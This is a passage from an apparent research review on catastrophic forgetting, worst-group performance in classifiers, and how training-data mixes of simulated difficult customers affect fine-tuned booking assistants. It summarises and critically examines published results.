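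Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They propose predicting how much a model forgets from how far training has moved its answers on the new task. They measure this change with the KL divergence, the mean of log(p_old / p_new) over the original model's answers. Suppose a model has two equally good ways of asking for missing details and uses each half the time. If the example replies always use one of them, supervised training may push the split to 99% and 1%, a divergence of about 1.6. A reward that treats both as correct creates no pressure to change the split.

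In a small image experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training doesn't inherently cause more forgetting. In language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation, and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which examined a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, may provide part of the answer. The model learned the task faster with supervised training, but this disrupted more of the internal circuits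 behind its earlier abilities.

Reinforcement learning can still forget within its own task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed individual problems and split the change in the average success rate into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

A problem's attained gain is the rise from its starting success rate to its best rate at any checkpoint, and its unrecovered loss is the fall from that best rate to the current one. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the attained gain averaged 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss 17.5, so the model's average success rate rose by 10.7 points. The losses were largest on problems that the model rarely solved at the start.

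A model can have an unrecovered loss on a problem and still solve it more often than the original model did. If the success rate rises from 10% to 60% and then falls to 40%, the loss is 20 points, but the rate is still above the original 10%. On mathematics and coding, however, the share of problems solved within many attempts did fall below the original model's level, as Yue and colleagues had also found.

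Shen and colleagues attribute the forgetting partly to the order of the training data. As the model changes, different problems provide a training signal, even though the dataset stays the same. To test whether order matters, they ran supervised training on the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order produced larger unrecovered losses in all six settings. Mixing earlier successes back in during reinforcement learning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea across tasks by having the latest model answer some old prompts and training it on the answers that score well. Neither method could directly protect performance in a user state for which the developer has no prompts.

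### Hidden or lost

A lower score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability is gone. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tested this by trying to restore a model's performance on an old task at different points during training on a new one. The restored score should have been near zero if the model had lost the knowledge behind the test answers, but it was close to 100% during the first 150 steps of the new training and 96% at the end.

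In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how performance can fall on cases the training data leaves out. They taught a small language model facts about two sets of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped with only one of the sets. The model's recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

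The collapse works much like the two-weight example. The model's internal representations of different people share a component, so training on new people shifts all the representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. The representations of the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model no longer outputs those facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, further training reverses the shift because of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared.

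Whether the ability is hidden or lost makes no difference to a customer who gets a bad reply, but it matters to the developer because a hidden ability may be much easier to restore.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned four models to reason in Greek and concluded that almost nothing the models seemed to forget was really forgotten. They separated lost ability from changed format in several ways:

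- They asked the same questions in another format. Fine-tuned models had scored 3.0 points lower on commonsense questions in all 12 training runs. When the researchers asked 300 of these questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.
- They counted replies without the final answer line that the prompt asked for. One Qwen model left it out 24% of the time, and its mathematics score fell from 92.9% to 83.3%. Among replies that included the line, the scores were 96.0% before and 95.8% after. The commonsense score was still 4 points lower on this measure, and the replies with an answer line may have been to easier questions.
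- They scored the probabilities that a model gave to listed answers, without having it write anything. The Qwen model's averages hardly changed. OpenAI's Gpt-OSS fell by 7.3 points in Greek, and 4.1 of those points came back when the researchers added a 2% dose of examples that showed how to close with an answer line.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct format, among other things, later cut the Qwen model's missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%. With random rewards, the figure was still 22%.

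The evidence for the other three models does not fully support the conclusion. The repaired Gpt-OSS gained 1.0 point on the English average, but that average includes an 11.4-point gain at choosing how a passage continues and a 5.0-point loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two Nvidia models lost 9.4 and 6.1 points on MMLU. All the models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Results from single runs are also noisy. Changing only the random seed moved one model's score on a Greek reasoning test by 7.7 points.

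Undoing part of the training can also restore performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 factual questions did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. Resetting the most-changed weights to their original values often did no harm and sometimes raised accuracy by more than 10%.

The choice of training questions also affected which facts the model answered well. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the facts it knew best answered 93% of test questions about such facts correctly, compared with 83% after training on facts it did not know. On facts it knew only slightly, it scored 24% after training on the best-known facts and 40% after training on slightly known ones. Both comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether accuracy on any group of facts fell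 below the original model's.

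## Experiments on classifiers with known groups

Researchers first measured the gap between average and worst-group scores cleanly in classifiers, because each answer is either right or wrong and most test cases in the standard datasets have a group label. Most of these classifiers started fine-tuning with a new last layer, so they have no meaningful score from before training. The experiments can therefore show that a model scores much lower on a rare group, but they can seldom show that training made it worse on that group.

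### Hidden groups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied X-ray classifiers whose labels were too coarse to show which patients the classifiers served badly. They looked for the missing groups in three ways:

- In schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes that matter and labels the test images accordingly. This finds only groups that the expert thinks of.
- In error auditing, an expert looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work, but a very rare group may supply too few mistakes to notice.
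- In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters the test images by the classifier's internal features and picks out clusters with high error rates. Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

Schema completion showed that a hip-fracture classifier with nearly perfect overall results did worse on some kinds of fracture. It detected 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of subtle ones. A subtle fracture was therefore about five times as likely to be missed as the average fracture.

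A second set of X-rays, of bones and joints, was labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Here the score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. It was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images and joint disease in 43%, so rarity can't explain the difference. Hardware is easy to see, whereas joint disease is subtle, and only 60% of its cases were originally labeled abnormal.

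The most worrying result came from an error audit in which a radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases that a chest X-ray classifier had missed. The radiologist noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference hidden in the overall AUC of 0.87. Patients without a drain are the untreated ones, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Clustering found the same split without a radiologist's help, with drains in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. Clustering found nothing useful in the bone and joint images.

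Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They link poor performance to four features: the group is rare, its labels are inaccurate, its visual signs are subtle, or a misleading cue stands in for the disease. A chatbot could pick up a cue like the chest drain if most of its training examples of distress came from conversations in which someone had already mentioned a helpline. It would then recognise distress best in conversations that already included such a mention. The problem has persisted in medicine, and *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists it among the recurring failures.

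### Birds on the wrong background

Unlike the chest drains, which were in the data by accident, the misleading cue in Waterbirds was put there deliberately. Sagawa and colleagues made this dataset, now a standard test, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest.

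| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A program that looked only at the background would get 95% of these images right but every image in the last two rows wrong. The test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so it contains enough of the rare combinations. When calculating average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training data.

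The fine-tuned network had already been trained on other photographs. The table compares its accuracy on the test images after average-loss training and after worst-group training.

| Setting | Average-loss: average | Average-loss: worst group | Worst-group: average | Worst-group: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
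| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found for each | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

After one pass of average-loss training, the classifier behaved much like the program that looks only at the background. Longer training helped the worst group a great deal but raised the average by only 3.5 points. Stopping early therefore hurts average-loss training, at least on these images, though it helps worst-group training. This is a concern for language models because developers usually fine-tune them for only a few passes.

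However, the effect didn't appear in the one text dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the misleading cue was a negation such as "never", which is common in contradictions. With average-loss training, BERT scored 66.0% on its worst group after 3 passes and 65.7% after 20. Worst-group training with 3 passes raised the worst-group score to 77.7% but lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Giving rare groups more weight, which worked well on the birds, did slightly worse here than average-loss training.

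The gain on the birds also came with more mistakes overall. In 1,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training data, the best classifier trained on worst-group loss would make about 35 more mistakes than the best one trained on average loss. About 12 of those images would show waterbirds on land, and the worst-group classifier would make about three fewer mistakes on them.

Rough group labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the rare group. They replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group training on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst true group, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with average-loss training. A rough guess at whether a user is upset might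 also be good enough for training if it tracks the user's real state about as well as lipstick tracks gender in these photographs.

### Model size

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger classifiers had lower average error but higher error on the worst group when training gave extra weight to the rare groups. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, and networks large enough to fit every training image got more than 60% wrong. On the birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model that fitted all the training data had 42.4%. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size.

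The proposed explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. The background rule fails on only 240 of the 4,795 bird images, so a large network can follow the rule and memorise the exceptions. A small network can't memorise them, and because they are weighted so heavily in training, it has to learn to use features of the bird itself.

Simulated data supported this account. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the common groups were much bigger and the misleading cue was easier to read than the true one. When all groups were the same size, the largest models did best. Discarding most of the common examples also helped large models. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well on average and on the worst group as a small model trained on all of it.

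LaBonte and colleagues later found that the effect of model size depends on how the developer balances the classes. Balancing means training the classifier on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which requires no labels for the background. They fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, the worst-group score stayed flat or fell as models grew.

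The best way to balance the classes depends on which class contains the rare groups. Discarding data hurt results on the bird photographs because it cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, whereas the celebrity photographs have no such small group in their larger class. A method that discards some of the larger class and repeats examples from the smaller one did best on the birds, with 81.1% accuracy on the worst group.

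The two papers also differ in the models they trained. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the width of a small network for the faces and put a simple classifier on top of a fixed network for the birds. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned whole pretrained models, which is closer to how developers build chatbots. But current chatbots are far larger than 101 million parameters, and neither paper shows how the trend continues at that size. Pretraining may matter more than size. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. A chatbot's pretraining text probably includes plenty of writing by upset and confused people, even if its fine-tuning data does not.

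### Which gaps the methods can close

Results on two or three datasets are weak evidence of whether a method will work elsewhere, so Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, medical images and text, training more than 10,000 models. They sorted the differences between training and test data into four kinds. For each kind, the table gives a rough equivalent for the booking assistant and the change in worst-group accuracy when they balanced the data for only one part of the network.

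| Kind of difference | Equivalent for the booking assistant | Balanced last layer | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Nearly all impatient customers in the data want a refund | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Few conversations call for a question | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few customers are impatient, whatever they want | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Missing attribute | No customer is impatient | −0.4 | −0.4 |

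In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels. They consistently helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but helped little with attribute imbalance and did not reliably help with attributes missing from the training data. One method raised the worst-group score from 27.7% to 33.1% on one dataset with missing groups, but gained less than a point on another and lost almost two on a third.

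If an assistant is fine-tuned only on cooperative customers, its fine-tuning data has no examples of impatient ones. This is a missing attribute, the kind of difference these methods handled worst. Rebalancing the data can improve the last layer of a bird classifier because the features already distinguish the birds from their backgrounds. For the assistant, the developer would need to collect examples of impatient customers or rely on what the model learned in pretraining.

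A poor rule for choosing between finished models can lower the worst-group score more than a poor choice of method. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. Choosing the point with the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group score 15.0 points below the best available, and on one set of chest X-rays the gap was 30.9 points. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Conversations have no classes, but a developer could separately score the cases where the assistant should book, ask a question or hand over to a person, and choose the version whose lowest score is highest.

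Models with high worst-group accuracy can also raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, across models, worst-group accuracy rose as worst-case precision fell. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. By analogy, an assistant that catches more distressed users might also treat more calm users as if in crisis.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA because it takes less compute than adjusting the whole model. Earlier work gave reason to suspect that it would lower accuracy on small groups. Removing weights and adding noise for privacy, which also limit how closely a model can fit its data, had both done so while overall accuracy stayed good.

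*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two 7-billion-parameter language models. The tasks included detecting hate speech against different religions, classifying faces and translating from Turkish. LoRA showed no consistent pattern of harming subgroups. It did worse than full fine-tuning on some groups with the weaker image model, but the difference disappeared with the stronger one. The number of added weights had little effect, and the result sometimes depended on the measure of fairness.

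This is evidence that LoRA is no worse than full fine-tuning for the groups tested, but both methods may still neglect the same groups. The tested groups were defined by traits such as religion, gender and race, so the result is weak evidence about distressed or impatient users.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

More recent work tries to automatically find groups on which a classifier does badly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) sorted medical images into 15 clusters by their features and the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most clusters and below 60% in the worst. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including the patient's age and sex, revealed no group that weak. On skin lesions, the classifier was only 5% accurate in one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant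 cases.

These clusters are hard to check because real data has no list of true hidden groups. To test their method on known groups, Bissoto and colleagues added artificial hospital tags to X-rays, and the method recovered the classifier's accuracy on the tagged and untagged images. The 5% figure needs more caution. To score so low, the classifier must have called nearly all of the benign lesions in the cluster malignant, and because its predictions helped to define the clusters, the method may partly have grouped false alarms together. However, the skin clusters also matched visible traits such as colour and size, so they were probably more than a list of errors.

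Even recorded attributes can mislead when they overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for overlap among race, age, breast density and imaging findings. After this adjustment, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the breast tissue pattern, still made the classifier more likely to miss an abnormality, while race and breast density had no significant association with misses. Likewise, an evaluator who found that a chatbot served one age group badly would need to check whether people of that age were more often confused or distressed when they used it.

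Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, define groups by named attributes, such as age band and image quality, so that people can understand them. They train a model to predict these attributes from the image, correct its probabilities using a small labelled sample, and use the predictions in place of the missing labels. Adding this step to five existing training methods on three datasets raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons and average performance in 11. Age showed the largest gap for retinal photographs and location on the body showed the largest for skin lesions, and Li and colleagues conclude that no single list of groups works everywhere. Similarly, a chatbot developer who tests only with distressed users could miss a larger problem with confused users.

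Emotional groups may be harder to find than groups defined by subject. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program that chose which online comments a person should label, so that it could learn to recognise a group from as few labels as possible. A few hundred labels were enough for comments associated with women or Christians. In the same setup, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels for groups defined by reactions such as "sad" and "disagree". A carefully tuned neural network did better, identifying "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that groups with a shared vocabulary are easier to learn. A user's distress often has no such vocabulary, though a reaction to a comment is different from the state of the person who wrote it.

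Other methods drop the assumption that groups are fixed and clearly separated:

- *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each case fits a description and checks whether errors rise with the score. This would suit distress, which comes in degrees.
- *CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for smaller groups inside a known one. Among the blond men in the celebrity photographs, for example, young men and men with rosy cheeks can be separate weak spots.
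- *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) finds groups in text from both the content and the model's behaviour, and updates them as training changes the model.

### From fixed labels to conversation

The background in the bird test never changes the right answer, so a classifier should ignore it. But an ideal assistant has to notice the user's state, so a method that works by making a model insensitive to the group could backfire in conversation.

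Replies to distressed messages are also harder to score. Every bird photograph has one correct label, but a person or another model has to judge each reply. If the judge is less reliable on distressed conversations, its errors may create part of an apparent gap or hide a real one.

In worst-group training on a fixed dataset, the size and difficulty of each group are set in advance, but an assistant's replies affect both. A developer who applied this method to old conversations would be training on the users the previous assistant had upset, and the new assistant may upset different people for different reasons.

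## Experiments that change which users appear in the training data

The classifier experiments used photographs and short texts. Shim and colleagues ran a more direct test in conversation, where users react to the model's answers. They fine-tuned small language models to book trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants, varied the kinds of customer in the training conversations, and scored the models separately with each kind of customer.

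### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim and colleagues took four behaviours from marketing research on customer service and from logs of real chatbot conversations. Their user simulator, built on the model GPT-4.1-mini, can produce each of them:

- Unavailable requests: the customer wants something the booking system can't do. In an example from Shim and colleagues, a customer asks for window seats, but the booking tool accepts only a train and a number of passengers. The simulator adds three such wishes to a task.
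- Tangential talk: the customer mixes chat with the booking, for instance by asking which sights to visit first, and complains if the assistant ignores it.
- Impatience: the customer insults, threatens or hurries the assistant when it reports a failure, or when it has all the details and still hasn't finished. Each such trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays sarcastic.
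- Incomplete messages: the customer writes very briefly ("Book train, 2") or presses send too early. The simulator imitates fragments from real logs and cuts off other messages at random points.

None of these four behaviours represents distress, and only impatience is clearly a user state. Customers who ask for unavailable services are often unsure what the system can do, which is close to confusion, but people who chat or send half a sentence may be perfectly calm.

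A failed booking is weak evidence about the assistant if the customer never gave the necessary details. The researchers therefore split each task into a list of pieces of information, such as the day of the train and the number of passengers, and had a language model tick off each piece as the customer mentioned it. When a message breaks off, any piece that was cut off stays on the list and the customer sends it later. If the customer tries to leave with pieces still on the list, the simulator adds them to the conversation. Another check keeps the customer from leaving while the assistant still has to make the booking.

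After each conversation, a model checked that the customer had supplied everything the assistant needed to complete the booking, and the researchers reran any conversation that failed. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed, and about half of those were the checker's mistakes. Even difficult customers therefore gave the assistant what it needed.

The test consisted of 89 tasks, each with bookings in more than one area, such as a restaurant and a train. The assistant had 30 steps per attempt, each a tool call or a message to the customer, and it succeeded only if the final booking database was exactly correct. It attempted each task four times, so each score is an average over 356 conversations. The score does not measure manners, so an assistant that insults an angry customer but makes the right bookings still succeeds.

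The step limit accounts for some of the difficulty, because conversations with difficult customers usually take longer. Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps for a 30-billion-parameter model that they had not fine-tuned. The gap between its scores with cooperative customers and with customers who sent incomplete messages shrank from 22 points to 14.

### Training on cooperative customers only

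GPT-4.1-mini also played the assistant in the training conversations. The researchers had it serve simulated cooperative customers and kept 1,308 successful conversations. Each step by the assistant became one training example, for a total of 25,511. They then fine-tuned two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion for one pass through the data, using a form of LoRA.

Before fine-tuning, these models mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded with more than 90% of cooperative customers but improved less with difficult ones, especially those who asked for something unavailable or sent incomplete messages. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.6% with cooperative customers, 73.0% with incomplete messages and 61.2% with requests for something unavailable.

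These results show that gains lagged for some users, but they don't show that fine-tuning made the model worse for anyone. The model started below 4%, which left it almost no room to fall, so the experiment could not have detected a decline of any practical size. Developers therefore can't use it to predict what would happen to a stronger model that already handles fragments fairly well.

GPT-4.1-mini's own scores show roughly what was achievable. It succeeded with 92.7% of cooperative customers, about 89% of those who made unavailable requests and about 88% of those who sent incomplete messages. The Qwen model almost matched it with cooperative customers but scored 28 and 15 points lower, respectively, with the other two groups. The information missing from incomplete messages can explain only a few points of the gap. Most of it arose because the cooperative conversations contained no examples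 of how GPT-4.1-mini handles these customers.

The fine-tuned models also had different weaknesses from models without this training. In the five models that Shim and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, tangential talk lowered success the most, by 29.1% on average. Other tests of finished models also show losses with varied users, such as the average drops of 4% to 20% in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), but these tests don't change the training data.

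Two kinds of error help explain the low scores. The assistant has to look up the instructions for a booking tool before using it. When customers asked for unavailable services, the fine-tuned Qwen model repeated lookups 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 times for cooperative customers. When messages were incomplete, it gave a tool a type of input that the tool doesn't have 0.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.17.

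Shim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made both errors, repeated lookups and invented inputs, more severe. Their figures don't establish this, because they compare the fine-tuned models with five other models, not with the same models before training. The fine-tuned models repeated lookups more often than four of those five when customers made unavailable requests, but invented inputs less often than at least four of them when messages were incomplete. A small model that almost never completes a booking may show few of these errors because it seldom gets far enough to make them.

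### Changing the state mix

The researchers then trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different set of 1,308 conversations. Cooperative customers made up 40% of this set and each difficult behaviour made up 15%. The table compares success rates after the two kinds of training.

| Simulated customer | Conversations in the mixed set | Cooperative training only | Mixed training | Change |
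|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | about 523 | 91.6% | 93.5% | +1.9 |
| Unavailable requests | about 196 | 61.2% | 85.7% | +24.5 |
| Incomplete messages | about 196 | 73.0% | 78.4% | +5.4 |

Training on about 196 conversations in which customers requested something unavailable brought the model to within 4 points of GPT-4.1-mini on that type of conversation. Removing about 785 cooperative conversations to make room for the difficult ones did not visibly worsen the model's performance with cooperative customers.

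The two training sets had the same number of conversations but probably not the same number of examples. Shim and colleagues report the number of examples only for the cooperative set. In their tests, GPT-4.1-mini took 18.9 steps on average with cooperative customers and between 20.7 and 23.2 with the difficult kinds. If the training conversations had similar lengths, the mixed set contained about 9% more examples. That difference is very unlikely to explain the gain of 24.5 points.

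Chance could account for the smaller changes. With 356 conversations per score, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points for cooperative customers and about 3 points for the other two rows. The true errors may be somewhat different, because the conversations are repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. The researchers also trained only one model on each mix, so the differences include variation between training runs, which was considerable in the Greek experiments. The gain for unavailable requests is far too large to attribute to chance, but the 5.4-point difference for incomplete messages is less certain.

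A third training set adds to the evidence that training on incomplete messages helps a model handle them. It doubled their share to 30% and gave each of the other difficult behaviours 10%. Success with incomplete messages was 73.0% with no such conversations in training, 78.4% with about 196, and 82.3% with about 392. GPT-4.1-mini scored 88%, so the first increase closed about a third of the original gap and the second about another quarter. Scores in other states fell slightly with the third set.

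Requests for unavailable services may have been easier to learn because they require essentially one new behavior, telling the customer that the service doesn't exist and continuing with the rest of the booking. Incomplete messages can break off anywhere, and the right response depends on what is missing.

We can learn little from these mixes about states that are present but rare. The share of each difficult behaviour rose from zero to at least 10%, whereas a given state might make up 1% of a collection of real conversations, which would be 13 conversations in a set of this size. We can't tell from this experiment whether 13 would have produced most of the gain or almost none of it.

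### The same models in an average

Suppose that 95% of the real customers are cooperative and that each of the four difficult behaviours accounts for 1.25%. The model with cooperative training would then have an average success rate of 90.8%, and the model with mixed training 93.1%. The difference of 2.3 points is small, and most of it has nothing to do with difficult customers:

- Cooperative customers contribute 0.95 × 1.9 = 1.8 points.
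- Unavailable requests contribute 0.0125 × 24.5 = 0.3 points.
- Incomplete messages contribute 0.0125 × 5.4 = 0.07 points.

The largest improvement in the experiment adds only 0.3 points to the aggregate metric. Most of the change in that metric comes from a 1.9-point difference that could easily be chance. The worst-group score shows the improvement much more clearly, rising from 61.2% to 78.4%. A developer who tested only with cooperative customers would see scores of 91.6% and 93.5% and might reasonably conclude that the two models were equally good.

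### How far the simulated customers resemble real ones

The same simulator generated the customers for both training and testing. The model with mixed training had therefore learned from the simulator's particular style of fragments and complaints, so some of its gain may not carry over to people who write differently.

To check how natural their simulator's conversations seemed, Shim and colleagues had nine people compare them with conversations from a simpler simulator, in which a language model was just told to behave badly. When customers showed two difficult behaviours at once, the judges found the new simulator's version more realistic about 60% of the time. It did clearly better on incomplete messages but worse on tangential talk. The judges compared the simulators only with each other, so the results don't show how closely either resembled real customers.

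Even the simulated cooperative customers may write more neatly than real ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised text, while real users rarely polish their messages. A language model playing a customer may keep some of those assistant habits. If so, training on simulated cooperative customers leaves out more of the variety in how real customers write than the label "cooperative" suggests.

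The simulated customers react to the assistant, so a better assistant receives fewer angry messages. A higher score with impatient customers can therefore mean that the assistant provokes less anger, handles anger better, or both.

### Variety of wording and of people

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to choose from a fixed list what a customer wanted. They trained it on about 13,000 opening messages that real customers had sent to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 opening messages that real customers had sent to chatbots.

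A language model rated customers' messages to human agents 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots. The ratings for useful detail, clarity and strength of emotion were about the same. A model trained on customers' conversations with human agents will therefore receive messages in a different style as soon as it replaces those agents, even if the customers and their problems stay the same.

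To prepare the model for this, Zhang and Yu had a language model rewrite the training messages in two styles. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse style, while the formal style adds a greeting and thanks. Compared with training on the original messages, accuracy changed as follows:

- Training only on terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%.
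- Training only on formal rewrites lowered it by 1.8%.
- Training on the originals and both kinds of rewrite raised it by 2.9%.

The terse rewrites imitated the way people write to chatbots, yet training on them alone made the model worse. Zhang and Yu attribute this to the rewrites' narrow range of styles. Another possible explanation is that rewriting removed clues to what the customer wanted, and that the combined set did well partly because it kept the original messages. Another of their results fits this explanation. Accuracy fell by 1.9% when they left the model unchanged and rewrote incoming chatbot messages to resemble the training data.

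The combined set also contained more examples, so its advantage could come from its size as well as its variety. A fairer comparison would use an equally large set with several rewrites of each message in a single style. But the gain can't have come from matching the average style of the test messages, because the combined set was on average more polite and grammatical than the originals, and so less like the way people write to chatbots.

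The improvement was modest. Zhang and Yu report only relative changes, but if the original model had been 80% accurate, a 2.9% gain would mean about 31 more correct answers out of 1,357. They also report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether customers with the tersest messages benefited most, or at all.

Adding more people to the data doesn't necessarily add variety. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that offers help without being asked, so it has to judge when to speak. GPT-4.1 played up to 1,000 invented people, each with 100 activities over a week, and reacted to the assistant's suggestions. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on data from 10, 100 or all 1,000 of these people.

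Most of the improvement came when the number of people in the training data rose from 10 to 100. Raising it to 1,000 multiplied the number of examples by ten, but the assistant's timing and the users' ratings of its help became slightly worse. The same pattern appeared for activities the researchers had kept out of training.

The invented people were demographically diverse, with ages, occupations, education and regions that closely followed those in a much larger collection based on US census statistics. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the additional people nevertheless repeated much the same preferences. A developer who adds users of more ages and professions may therefore still fail to cover difficult conversations. Age and profession are fixed traits, and adding users who vary in them provides no examples of panic if those users are all calm.

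This plateau may be due to GPT-4.1, which both wrote the training data and played the users in the main test, and which may have a narrower range of preferences than real people. The scores also depended heavily on which model played the user. The trained assistant's decisions about when to speak matched the user's wishes 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. Because the scores are averages over all the invented people, a few unusual ones could have gained from the larger set without changing the result much.

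### Variety when the volume stays the same

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, allows a cleaner comparison. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the student writes its own answer to a prompt. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the student gets corrections in situations it has reached itself.

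The paper uses "state" for a position in the generated text, meaning the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. "Position" is clearer here because "state" could be mistaken for the user's condition. A 5,000-token answer contains 5,000 positions, so a single prompt can provide a lot of training.

To measure variety, Fu and colleagues sorted positions from a full training run into 200 clusters, using the teacher's internal representation of the text. They counted how many of these clusters the student reached when it trained on fewer prompts. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter student after 300 steps of training on mathematics problems. The student started at 59.1% accuracy. Every run used 64 answers per step.

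| Training prompts | Clusters reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 16 similar ones | about 77% | 69.9% |
| 16 varied ones | 98.9% | 70.9% |
| Full set of about 17,000 | 100% | 70.8% |

Sixteen varied problems did as well as the full set. Their accuracy was also one point higher than that of 16 similar problems, which is evidence for variety because the number of prompts was the same. That one-point gain came with 22 percentage points more coverage of the clusters, whereas going from one prompt to 16 similar ones raised accuracy by 3 points and coverage by only about 5. The share of clusters reached is therefore only a rough guide to how much a student will learn.

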